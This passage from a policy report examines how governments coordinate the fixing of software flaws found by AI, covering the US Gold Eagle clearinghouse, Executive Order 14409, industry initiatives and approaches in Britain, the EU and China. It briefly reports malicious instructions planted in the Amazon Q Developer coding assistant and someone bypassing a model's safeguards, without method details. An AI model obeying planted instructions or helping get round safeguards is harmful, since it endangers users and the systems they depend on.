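| Public purchasing | As contracts come up for renewal | Government suppliers, and often their other customers | Small suppliers may stop bidding |
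| Subsidy | Fast once the money is approved | Organisations that would act if they could afford to | Some recipients would have acted anyway; work may stop when the money does |
| Liability | Slow, because courts act after the harm | Firms with assets to lose | Firms may overspend on precautions or hide mistakes |
| Mandate | Slow to write, quicker once in force | Everyone the law covers | Small providers may close, and a bad rule affects everyone |

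Voluntary agreements suit testing and reporting at first, because developers have the knowledge and the methods are still changing. However, CNAS expects voluntary sharing to become inadequate as developers have more to lose by being open. It recommends that the White House and CAISI plan now for mandatory testing and reporting, in case they need it. A credible plan might also make the voluntary system last longer, since developers would know what would replace it.

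Government purchasing is a good way to introduce security standards. A government can refuse to buy AI products that do not meet them, without passing a law that covers every company. Suppliers will often sell the improved product to other customers too, because maintaining two versions is expensive. But purchasing rules have little effect on models the government does not buy.

Standards for AI agents could start with permissions. Larry Clinton, who heads the Internet Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that agents an organisation no longer uses often keep their passwords and data connections. A standard could require organisations to list their agents, including those built into other products, and cancel each agent's access when its work ends.

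Clinton's group gathered reports from security chiefs in defence, energy, health care, finance and information technology. The chiefs in all five sectors preferred incentives that varied with the risk, rather than uniform mandates. This is unsurprising, since mandates would apply to the companies they work for. The group used AI tools to pick out the common concerns, which may have made the sectors sound more alike than they are.

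The group warns that rules written for large companies can force small but essential providers out of business, and this concern is still hard to dismiss. The group also acknowledges that nearly all the incentives it prefers rely on independent assessment, and that there are too few competent assessors. If two people spent a week each year inspecting each of 5,000 hospitals, the country would need about 220 full-time inspectors working 45 weeks a year. Mandates would have the same problem, because a regulator also needs to know whether organisations comply.

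Mandates make most sense where a failure could kill people and the organisation can afford to comply. Liability suits well-funded software companies better than volunteers or rural hospitals. Subsidies make more sense for hospitals that want to install a patch but lack the staff to do it.

### Paying for the fixes

Subsidizing installation would cost more than running a clearinghouse for reports. Suppose a security technician costs $120,000 a year and can serve four rural hospitals. Covering 1,000 hospitals would take 250 technicians and cost $30 million a year, almost four times what O'Brien and colleagues propose for the clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would still be worthwhile, because ranking the flaws well would keep those technicians from wasting time on harmless ones.

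The government should not have to pay for everything. Public money is most useful for hospitals and water companies that cannot pass the cost on to customers. The government could make part of a hospital's grant depend on how quickly it installs urgent patches, so that the money pays for repairs instead of equipment that nobody has time to use.

### Should AI count as critical infrastructure?

In the United States, the president can designate a sector as critical infrastructure, which gives it a lead agency and formal channels for working with government. *The Invisible Backbone*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for designating AI. It relies on four tests from CISA: the sector must form a coherent whole, its disruption must be able to cause serious national harm, existing arrangements must be inadequate, and designation must bring real benefits.

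The argument is strongest on disruption, because many services depend on the same few models. In July 2025, an attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because of a syntax error. A lead agency could study such near misses, map which services depend on which models, and share intelligence about attackers. The designation would also bring the AI sector under a 2022 law that requires companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours.

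The first argument against designation is that the sector is too broad. Americans for Responsible Innovation counts models, data centres, chip factories and the services that deliver AI to customers as part of it, and these have different owners and face different threats. Proposals to designate space systems and the biotechnology economy both failed in 2024. Officials said space was already part of many other sectors, and the risks to biotechnology were not distinctive enough.

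Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that AI has no regulator comparable to those for space, and that threats such as poisoned training data and stolen models have no parallel elsewhere. This answers the objection about biotechnology well, but the objection about space less well, since AI is at least as widely spread through other sectors. Clinton doubts that sector-by-sector policy still makes sense, because AI may erase the boundaries between sectors.

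A designation would also leave much of the work undone. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to act separately on enforceable security standards for AI data centres and on research funding. The rural hospital already belongs to a designated sector, health care, and still has only two technicians.

A narrower version looks more promising. The government could start with the models and data centres whose failure would disrupt many essential services. Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan includes a list of "systemically important" entities, which would be useful with or without a new sector. Australia's infrastructure law already covers AI infrastructure that serves the government or other critical infrastructure, though the expert study recommends extending it to all AI infrastructure.

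### Is resilience a competitive advantage?

Some failures will happen however well a country tests and patches. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND Corporation paper, Jackson (2026) argues that countries that handle these failures well could gain more from AI than countries that develop it first. The benefit that matters in the long run is what remains after accidents, misuse and disruption.

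Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up that adopts advanced AI later than the winner but has costs 5 percent lower. If AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and the winner's costs are 90, the winner gains 10 a year. The runner-up starts five years later with costs of 85.5 and gains 14.5 a year. Its total gains overtake the winner's about 16 years after the winner started.

The result depends heavily on the size of the costs. If the winner's costs were only 20, the runner-up's would be 19, and the runner-up would need about 405 years to catch up. If the winner's costs were 102, it would lose 2 a year while the runner-up gained 3.1. Resilience is therefore a strong competitive strategy only if AI's harms nearly equal or exceed its benefits. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less when the costs are small. Jackson also assumes that costs stay constant, which would be surprising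 for such a new technology.

Resilience is not free either. In the example with costs of 90, the precautions save 4.5 a year, so they are worth buying only if they cost less than that. Many of Jackson's suggestions are fairly cheap:

- Individuals could keep some money in an account that their AI agent cannot reach.
- Firms could limit how many orders an agent can place in an hour, and keep a way to switch it off.
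- Infrastructure operators could preserve manual controls, and data centres could learn to isolate one customer's faulty system without shutting down everyone else's.
- Local governments could find out in advance whether they have the authority to disconnect a system that is causing damage.
- National governments could design liability and insurance rules that reward these precautions, and decide who would cover losses too large for private insurers.

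These measures are worth taking even if the country is not in a race with others. A hospital whose staff can set doses by hand is safer during a cyberattack, a failed patch or an ordinary power cut.

### Would security duties slow useful adoption?

The main objection to a national strategy is that it would delay the benefits of AI. Good Ancestors cites an analysis by Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia, which found that slow adoption would make AI worth 61 percent less to the Australian economy than fast adoption would. Microsoft and the council would gain from faster adoption, but the objection is reasonable, because a security rule that keeps a good diagnostic tool out of a hospital for a year can harm patients.

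CNAS replies that managing risk is a "prerequisite" for progress, because a disaster could turn the public against AI, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear power. Good Ancestors makes a similar argument about trust, citing a survey in which only 36 percent of Australians were willing to trust AI. But half of the Australians in the same survey used AI regularly, so low trust does not stop everyone from using it. It is also unclear how far new rules would increase trust.

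How clearly a government writes its AI rules may matter more than how many it writes. Davis, Santow and Vallee argue in *AI, Productivity, and Australia's Choice of Regulatory Framework* that reducing ambiguity in regulation would help Australia gain more from AI. A hospital that does not know whether it may use an AI tool, or who is liable if the tool fails, has a reason to wait even if no law forbids the tool.

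Whether a security review is worth the delay also depends on what the tool can do. Suppose an AI agent that books appointments would save a hospital $10,000 a month, so a two-month review would cost $20,000 in lost savings. If the agent can read every patient's records, a breach might cost $2 million, and a review that cuts the chance of one from 2 percent to 0.5 percent saves an expected $30,000. If the agent can see only the appointment calendar and a breach would cost $100,000, the same review saves an expected $1,500. The hospital should review the agent that can read records, and could let the calendar-only agent start work in the meantime.

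## How well is the United States' attempt working?

Nobody outside the US government can yet tell whether its main effort, a national clearinghouse for software flaws called Gold Eagle, is helping people fix vulnerabilities faster. President Trump ordered federal agencies to set up the clearinghouse in June 2026, and it opened in July, but by early December the government had apparently published no count of the flaws Gold Eagle had helped fix. The clearinghouse could be useful for checking and ranking reports. It does less for the slower work of writing and installing patches, because the order included no new money and no new power over private companies.

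### What Executive Order 14409 requires

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse, in consultation with CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cyber director, who advises the president on cyber policy. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse would keep participants from scanning the same software twice, check that the flaws they found were real, and coordinate the repair of the most important ones.

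CISA also had 30 days to issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies and to "facilitate access" to security tools for small operators, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The tools may include the most capable AI models. This part of the order most directly addresses the rural hospital's problem, but the hospital could still have too few technicians. If an AI assistant raised its two technicians' output from ten patches a month to 13, they would still fall behind when 15 arrive.

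It is also unclear who would pay for the tools. In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested clearinghouse funding for the next fiscal year. The order did direct the White House budget office to look for grants it could redirect, but only to applicants developing AI that detects vulnerabilities. Detection is already the fastest part of the process, so grants for repairs would probably have helped more.

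Under the order's other main provision, the NSA's director decides which new AI models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". These partners are the first outside companies to receive the model, and they may get it long before the public does. If a developer gives them a model two months before public release, the government could have it three months before.

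Developers and the government can choose those partners together. The maker of the hospital's pump software, for example, could get a new model early and look for flaws in its own code before attackers had a model as good. The government's 30 days are useful mainly for planning, and the repairs would have to happen while the partners have the model. Even two months is short, given that organisations took an average of 43 days to fix flaws that attackers were already known to exploit.

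Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let NIST test their major new models before and after release, but those agreements did not cover every leading developer. The Congressional Research Service warned that, under the new arrangement, developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

Open-weight models are a bigger gap. The administration left them out of its framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), which mentions the advanced Chinese models Kimi K3 and Qwen. Defenders who get early access to a restricted American model keep their head start only until someone releases a comparable model that anyone can download.

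### Is voluntary access really licensing?

The order states that nothing in its section on AI models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. The administration's actions over the following weeks made that assurance harder to rely on.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public loses access |
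| 26 June | OpenAI limits its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
| Early August | The administration reportedly finishes the voluntary framework but does not publish it |

Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare. Conner made the argument earlier in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but together the steps let the president decide which models companies may release, when, and to whom. A company that has just seen the government force a rival's models offline will find it hard to refuse a request.

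The order and the export controls do not conflict legally, because the order's denial that it creates a licensing system applies only to one section, and the Commerce Department relied on separate export laws. Just Security, another legal publication, argued that the order could not have created a licensing system anyway, because that would need a basis in statute. The denial is therefore accurate about the order, but developers can infer little from it about what the government will do.

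The evidence that the framework is compulsory in practice comes mainly from two cases, two weeks apart. The OpenAI case is still telling, because the company waited for the government even though it wanted to release its model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch and called the limited one "bad news".

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action against Anthropic the worst version of licensing, because it came after release, followed no agreed threshold, and apparently began with a report from Amazon that someone had bypassed the model's safeguards. A formal licence would at least have known rules. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to create a temporary power to impose such restrictions, with public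 disclosure and court review.

The lack of rules also affects defenders. De Mooy (2026) criticised the framework's secrecy in August in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, and in October Conner was still asking which models it covered. A hospital software company cannot plan to use a new model without knowing whether it could qualify as a trusted partner. Any company using Fable to repair its own code in June would have lost the model, along with everyone else, until the government relaxed its restrictions weeks later.

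### How a report moves through Gold Eagle

Suppose a researcher's AI tool finds a flaw in a free software library that the hospital's pump program uses. The researcher can report it through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a website that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute runs with CISA's support. When Gold Eagle launched in July, Cybersecurity Dive reported that anyone would be able to send it flaws through VINCE.

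On CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, a researcher gives the product and version, a technical description, and the conditions an attacker would need, and may use a pseudonym. The researcher then gets a confirmation email with a tracking number, and the report stays "pending" while coordinators decide whether to take the case, according to CERT/CC's *Case Handling*.

Official descriptions of what happens next differ somewhat. In July the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, called the platform built with Carnegie Mellon the "intake portion" of the clearinghouse, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. In August CISA described Gold Eagle as software that supports VINCE. ExecutiveGov reported that Gold Eagle checks AI-generated reports and removes duplicates, and that qualifying reports become VINCE cases. The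 two accounts could both be right if AI developers send their findings in bulk through Gold Eagle while individual researchers fill in the form.

The place to report vulnerabilities has also been changing. According to a notice on CERT/CC's form, a new CISA platform, VINCE-NT, was to launch on 17 September, and CISA would require anyone reporting to it to use that platform after 17 November. A researcher who keeps using the old form can still reach CERT/CC but should not expect CISA to act.

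Engineers from government and industry then rank the flaw, and the library's maintainers have to write a patch. The pump company adds the patched library to its program, and the hospital's technicians install the update.

| Step | Who acts | Who can compel it |
|---|---|---|
| Report the flaw | Researcher or AI developer | Nobody |
| Check the report and remove duplicates | Gold Eagle's software, analysts at CERT/CC and CISA | The government, over its own staff and contractors |
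| Rank the flaw | Government and industry engineers | The government, over its own staff |
| Write the patch | The library's maintainers | Nobody |
| Add the patch to the pump program | The pump company | Nobody through Gold Eagle |
| Install the update | The hospital | Nobody through Gold Eagle; CISA can order civilian federal agencies to install patches |

The law behind CISA's disclosure work has the same limit. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* cites a provision under which the homeland security secretary "may" develop procedures for coordinating disclosures. This allows the department to offer help but does not oblige software companies to accept it. Regulators can sometimes go further with the companies they supervise. New York's financial regulator recommended, but did not require, that firms review how quickly they fix flaws, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's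 *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

The government mostly controls the middle of the process, which limits how much time it can save. Suppose checking and ranking a report takes 14 days, the maintainers and the pump company take 60 days to produce an update, and the hospital takes 43 days to install it, for a total of 117 days. If Gold Eagle cuts the first stage to two days, the total falls to 105, a saving of about 10 percent. If it also sends the maintainers a tested patch that cuts the second stage to 20 days, the total falls to 65. Gold Eagle would therefore help much more by supplying repairs than by processing reports faster.

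### The government's claims and the critics' doubts

In its launch announcement, the White House (2026) claimed that Gold Eagle would coordinate patches "at a speed and scale never seen before". It expected the clearinghouse to reduce duplicated scanning and give defenders better information, and said that the clearinghouse was already receiving and ranking reports. It gave no figures to support these claims and did not name the companies taking part, although Anthropic has said it would participate.

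A month later, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security warned in Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC did not have enough money for the analysts it would need, so reports could wait weeks or months. Anthropic alone sent open-source maintainers about 150 reports a week between May and November. If each one took an analyst four hours to check, the work would require 15 full-time analysts. The Software Engineering Institute plans to use automation and AI to analyse and rank reports. If software could settle two-thirds of Anthropic's reports, five analysts could check the rest, but Gold Eagle is supposed to serve everyone.

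Dan Lorenc, head of the software security company Chainguard, considers the worry about checking reports "probably a bit outdated" because organisations have become better at separating real flaws from false ones. Anthropic's results support this, since outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed. But a public form also attracts reports from people with weaker tools and less patience, and Anthropic's rate is weak evidence of how accurate those reports are.

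A clearinghouse also depends on people choosing to use it. Moussouris notes that it can prevent duplicate scanning only among its own participants, while researchers elsewhere will scan what they like and write directly to maintainers. Lorenc expects people to contact the software's owner first and turn to Gold Eagle when a flaw needs national coordination. That division of work seems reasonable, though it means Gold Eagle will see only a small share of all flaws. It could still be useful if that share includes the ones that affect many hospitals and banks.

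Companies may also hesitate for legal reasons. At the launch, a White House official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress let the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information lapse, and the latest stopgap extends that law only until 11 December. Shane Barney, a former security chief at a federal agency, complained in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that there was little detail about how the government would protect companies that report flaws. Such protection matters most when a flaw has no fix, because reporting it creates a record that the company knew its product was unsafe.

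Few of the specialists defend the decision to have the Treasury lead. It was chosen partly because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. But Moussouris argues that researchers and software companies have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and working with CISA, and that the Treasury has neither those relationships nor experience coordinating disclosures. The damage may be limited, because researchers still submit reports to CERT/CC and CISA. The Treasury's inexperience matters more for decisions about money and priorities.

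### One store of unpatched flaws

A central collection of unpatched flaws is an attractive target, as both Moussouris and the Congressional Research Service point out. Suppose 1,000 software projects each hold details of five unpatched flaws, and attackers have a 1 percent chance of breaking into any one project. On average, they would steal 50 flaws. If a central store holds all 5,000 and attackers have the same 1 percent chance of breaking into it, the expected loss is also 50, but one success would give them all 5,000. Attackers will therefore try much harder to break into the store. The projects also keep their own copies, so the store adds to the existing risk.

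CISA's recent security record is a concern. According to Luta Security, keys to CISA's Amazon cloud services sat in a public code repository for six months, which Moussouris blames on missing procedures for passing on and escalating warnings. In July, officials said they were still building a way to share details of flaws without leaking them. They could reduce the danger by deleting the technical details once the software's owner has them and keeping only a fingerprint of the kind Anthropic publishes.

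### What Gold Eagle could do well

Moussouris is one of Gold Eagle's sharpest critics but thinks it could be valuable if the government runs and funds it well. A clearinghouse that checked findings before maintainers saw them, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected would "convert AI noise into defensive signal". Moussouris advises the government to start small by practising on known flaws, because a weak process will fail sooner when new discoveries arrive in large numbers.

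The specialists were most positive about warnings. US intelligence agencies know things about foreign attackers that a software company cannot find out, including which industries they are preparing to attack. The government could use that knowledge to tell maintainers which flaws to fix first. It could also tell a hospital how to protect a pump that has no patch, for example by moving it to a separate network. Users sometimes write their own patches for software its makers no longer support, and Gold Eagle could make sure other users hear about them.

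Gold Eagle should not try to rank patches for every organisation. CISA's new directive on security updates gives federal agencies four criteria for deciding what to fix first, and Moussouris argues that at least two of them depend on the organisation. A flaw in a program that prints labels may be trivial at a bank and dangerous in a hospital pharmacy. It would probably be best for the government to report which flaws attackers are using and for the hospital to judge how much it depends on the affected program.

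### CISA's smaller role

Many of Gold Eagle's difficulties come from the decline of CISA, the agency that would have been the obvious leader. By June 2026 the Trump administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. CISA had not had a Senate-confirmed director since Trump took office, and the White House was proposing to cut its budget by another $700 million. The administration had also ended an important arrangement for working with industry and frozen many partnerships with infrastructure operators.

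Two people familiar with the government's response to Mythos told Axios in May that CISA had played a secondary role (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). One of them said that Nick Andersen, the CISA official who joined early White House calls with technology companies, had little influence on the process. These accounts are anonymous, but they are consistent with the order issued a week later, which put the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse and the NSA's director in charge of designating models.

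CISA still received much of the practical work, including writing the directives, expanding its services and helping to run Gold Eagle. IANS's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026) quotes Lisa Perdelwitz, one of the security firm's advisers, who doubted that the agency had enough staff and expertise left to build programmes that work in practice. It might have to rely more on AI tools to make up for the missing staff. These tools can sort reports, but they can't easily replace an official whom a hospital's technicians know and will call.

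An earlier project suggests these doubts are justified. In 2025 the White House ordered a centre where companies could share intelligence about AI security. In February 2026 Andersen said talks were continuing and he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Gold Eagle began work much faster, about six weeks after the order, probably because it could build on VINCE and had the White House's attention.

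### More coordinators

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. In *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, Geller (2026) reported that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project, although working with infrastructure operators is one of CISA's main jobs.

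The task force joined many government bodies already working on AI security. The national cyber director's office led much of the work on the June order with only a few dozen staff, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was central to the response to Mythos, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. The Treasury, CISA, the Pentagon and the NSA also have roles, and the Commerce Department imposed the export controls on Anthropic.

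Sharing the work among agencies is sensible because no single agency understands banks, spies and software equally well, but it risks leaving nobody able to settle disagreements between them. If the NSA wants to keep a software flaw secret for its own operations and CISA wants to warn hospitals about it, someone has to choose. According to an article in Lawfare, Congress created the national cyber director's office to coordinate policy across agencies after earlier attempts failed to produce a lasting coordinator. A new task force could strengthen that office by settling disputes quickly, or weaken it by giving agencies a second place to appeal.

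The White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), released on 26 November after that month's outages, describes a "coordinated, whole-of-government effort" that includes modernising federal systems. The government can do that work on its own authority, and it is worth doing, but it will not help a hospital that cannot install its patches.

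### Could industry do the job alone?

Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of the AI coding security company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that there was "no need for the government to step in here" because the private sector was doing a great job. Companies had moved quickly, announcing three projects of their own in the month or so before Gold Eagle opened.

| Project | Who runs it | Main job | Publicly named supporters |
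|---|---|---|---|
| Akrites | Linux Foundation | Coordinates disclosure for open-source software | Anthropic, Microsoft |
| Athena | Chainguard | Organises findings about open-source software | Cisco, Cloudflare, JPMorgan Chase |
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Sells fixes | IBM, Red Hat |
| Gold Eagle | Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon | Checks, ranks and passes on reports | Anthropic |

The industry projects have some clear advantages. The developers of the best bug-finding models support Akrites and Athena, and the Linux Foundation already works with many of the maintainers who write the patches. A company that sells fixes has a reason to make them easy to install, because customers will otherwise stop paying. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, questioned why the government had not put more resources into existing arrangements instead of creating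 another clearinghouse.

The overlap could also create work for maintainers, who would have four reports to compare if a researcher sent the same flaw to all four bodies and each passed it on. Lorenc, whose company runs Athena, hopes the projects can cooperate and predicts "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". A government that wants to prevent duplicated work could start by drawing up that flowchart, which doesn't exist yet.

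The private sector has done well at finding software flaws but poorly at fixing them. Project Glasswing's partners have found far more flaws than anyone expected a year ago, yet only 12 percent of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported had a patch by November. The new projects may improve on that, but their supporters will naturally prioritize the software they use themselves. Companies that sell fixes also have little commercial incentive to serve a rural hospital with an unusual pump controller.

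Companies have asked for more government help. On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The warning soon had more than 150 signatories, including Google, the security company CrowdStrike and several major banks, TechInformed reported.

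OpenAI's letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks governments to coordinate and fund defence, starting with essential services that lack staff or money. It also calls for hands-on help for hospitals, water companies and local governments. These are the right priorities, although many of the signatories sell the AI models and security products that governments would pay for.

The signatories also set duties for themselves, saying that AI developers should provide "significant funding", training and support to defenders with few resources. The companies that pledged money after Heartbleed specified a sum, but this letter contains no sums, deadlines or named recipients, so nobody could show that a company had broken its promise.

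Stamos's proposal is less hostile to government than the remark suggests. Stamos wants to rebuild CISA's staff and its relationships with companies, because Congress gave CISA the job of warning people about vulnerabilities. The disagreement is mostly about whether the government needed a new clearinghouse under the Treasury. Stamos and Ringler have the better argument here, since Gold Eagle relies on CISA and CERT/CC anyway. But now that Gold Eagle exists, moving its leadership to a properly staffed CISA would be less disruptive than closing it.

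The government has to do some of the work, whichever body leads. Companies cannot give one another immunity from lawsuits, order federal agencies to install patches, or collect intelligence on foreign attackers. They could pay for technicians at rural hospitals, but they probably won't pay for enough of them because of the free-rider problem. States may do some of this work. In August, California announced an AI Cyber Defense Program to help find flaws and respond to attacks on state systems and critical infrastructure.

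### How would anyone know whether Gold Eagle works?

The order set deadlines for creating programmes but no target for repairing flaws. The agencies can therefore meet all its requirements without making any hospital safer. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline of how many flaws organisations fix, how long they take and how often the same flaws return. Without one, Moussouris warned, nobody will know whether the clearinghouse helped.

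Without knowing how often maintainers patched similar flaws before Gold Eagle, a large number of patches would be little evidence that it is working. Suppose Gold Eagle passes on 2,000 flaws in a year, and maintainers patch 1,300 of them within 90 days. If they used to patch 60 percent of similar flaws in that time, they would have patched 1,200 anyway, so Gold Eagle accounts for 100 patches. If they used to patch 20 percent, it accounts for 900.

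A before-and-after comparison could still mislead, because AI tools are improving and maintainers may fix flaws faster even without help. A staggered trial like the one with the Heartbleed warnings would be more reliable. When Gold Eagle has enough engineers to write patches for only half the projects that want them, it could choose those projects by lottery and measure how much sooner their users are safe than users of the other projects. It should exclude the most dangerous flaws from the lottery and send help for those immediately.

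## How do other countries coordinate, and where does a national approach stop?

Britain, the European Union, China and Estonia rely on legal duties more than the United States does, but they impose them on different people. The most useful results come from Britain and cover only the government's own systems. A national approach has less control when the software, the model or the person who finds the flaw is abroad. It can also do harm, because a government that helps to fix flaws may want to keep some secret for spying.

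| | Who leads | What is compulsory | Who is covered | What has been measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Ministers, with a taskforce that reports to the prime minister | Incident reports; a Bill would make them faster | Essential services and some digital firms; the Bill would add more | Flaws found and repair times in government |
| European Union | The Commission proposes laws and national authorities enforce them | Reports of exploited flaws now; secure products from December 2027 | Firms that sell digital products in the EU, and essential services | Little so far, because the duties are new |
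| China | Central ministries and the Communist Party | Reports of new flaws to the state within two days | Firms that supply network products in China | Little that outsiders can check |
| Estonia | Ministries, with companies and universities | EU law; the 2026 doctrine binds nobody | Under the doctrine, a whole country, in three tiers | Nothing yet for the doctrine |

### Britain

Britain has started with code that its government owns. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister told Parliament that two pilots had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. But in a press release the same day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office called them potential vulnerabilities.

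The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes the first pilot, in which staff from nine public bodies met weekly for a month to scan code the government had already published. They made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on the AI models, or about £32 per finding. Because of one flaw, a stranger who posted a specially worded comment could have run code on a machine that helped build a government service, then stolen access keys and perhaps tampered with the project.

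The staff fixed every critical weakness and saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. Some findings were less urgent because another safeguard already reduced the danger.

The £13,000 doesn't include wages. If each finding took four hours of a specialist's time at £50 an hour, the labour would cost about £81,000, six times as much as the models. One team saved some of that labour by having a chain of six AI agents challenge each finding before a person checked it. The centre concluded that the design of such checks mattered more than which leading model a team used.

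Repair times are better evidence than a count of flaws. Narayan said a central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix identified weaknesses from 50 days to eight (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). If attackers needed ten days to exploit a published flaw, that would eliminate a 40-day exposure window. Narayan credited the monitoring service rather than the AI pilots, which suggests that ordinary coordination can greatly speed up repairs when the coordinator and the owner work for the same government.

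For companies, Britain is relying on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament in late November. It would require an initial incident report within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT would also have to warn affected customers. A hospital that received a warning could disconnect its pumps from a contractor's network. But the duty to warn customers starts only after the full report, so the hospital might not learn of an incident until three days after the contractor did.

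The Bill covers foreign firms that provide the relevant services in Britain, but is narrower and less prescriptive than the equivalent EU law, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. Ministers are considering how organisations could report near misses involving AI, and are separately preparing for emergencies caused by AI agents.

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists who test advanced models, and in October they were evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Their access depends on goodwill, and Muncaster reported that the Trump administration had earlier blocked testers outside the United States and that British officials had to negotiate with the developers and Washington. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by a group of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the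 lack of a legal right to test models among ten gaps in British policy. The committee also noted that nothing guarantees action when the institute and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe.

An amendment that ministers tabled on 19 October might fill part of that gap. Smith (2026) argues in an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, that the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, order tests and punish those that refuse, if an essential service relied on their models. Smith objects that Parliament had little time to examine the clause and that Britain depends on American and Chinese models. Smith also cites research in which, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU. Those shares are small, but a delay would be harmful if it kept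 British defenders from the best bug-finding model.

Responsibility is spread widely. A taskforce under Lord Vallance leads the broader work on AI, while three ministers share the job of protecting government systems. Wilton Park's *The threat horizon*, a conference report on British resilience, reports that departments work separately and that companies that want to help hear too little from government. The October measures add several promising projects but do not obviously solve these problems.

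### The European Union

The EU makes manufacturers responsible for the first report. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product. Business Quarter's *EU cyber reporting rules enter force* (2026) describes how they send it to a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, instead of notifying several bodies separately. A fuller notice must follow within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

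This duty leaves out most flaws, because attackers never exploit most of them. The narrow scope is sensible, since a platform that received reports of every flaw would soon have a backlog like that of the US National Vulnerability Database. But the Act's reporting rules do little to speed up repairs before an attack begins.

From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable flaws and to provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse, cannot make any company do this. The Act also applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, and they may find it cheaper to improve a product everywhere than to make a separate European version.

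The Act would help a rural hospital less than one might expect. It covers the hospital's routers but not its infusion pumps, because medical devices have their own EU law. It also largely exempts volunteers who write free software without a commercial purpose. The exemption is fair to them, but open-source software has the largest known backlog of unpatched flaws.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include cybersecurity requirements, were originally due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Under this proposal, an AI system that sets doses inside a medical pump could be exempt from the Act's cybersecurity requirements until 2028, although medical device law would still apply.

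### China

China's central government sets the direction. In August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, set AI adoption targets for 2027 and 2030 and told ministries and provinces to spread AI through the economy. On 3 November 2026 the economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, the news site ifeng reported. The announcement itself imposed no new duties.

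China's rules on software flaws are older and stricter than the EU's. Under the Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products, in force since September 2021, a company must tell the industry ministry within two days of learning about a flaw in its product. Unlike the EU's duty, this applies whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw. Researchers may not normally publish a flaw before there is a patch, and they may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

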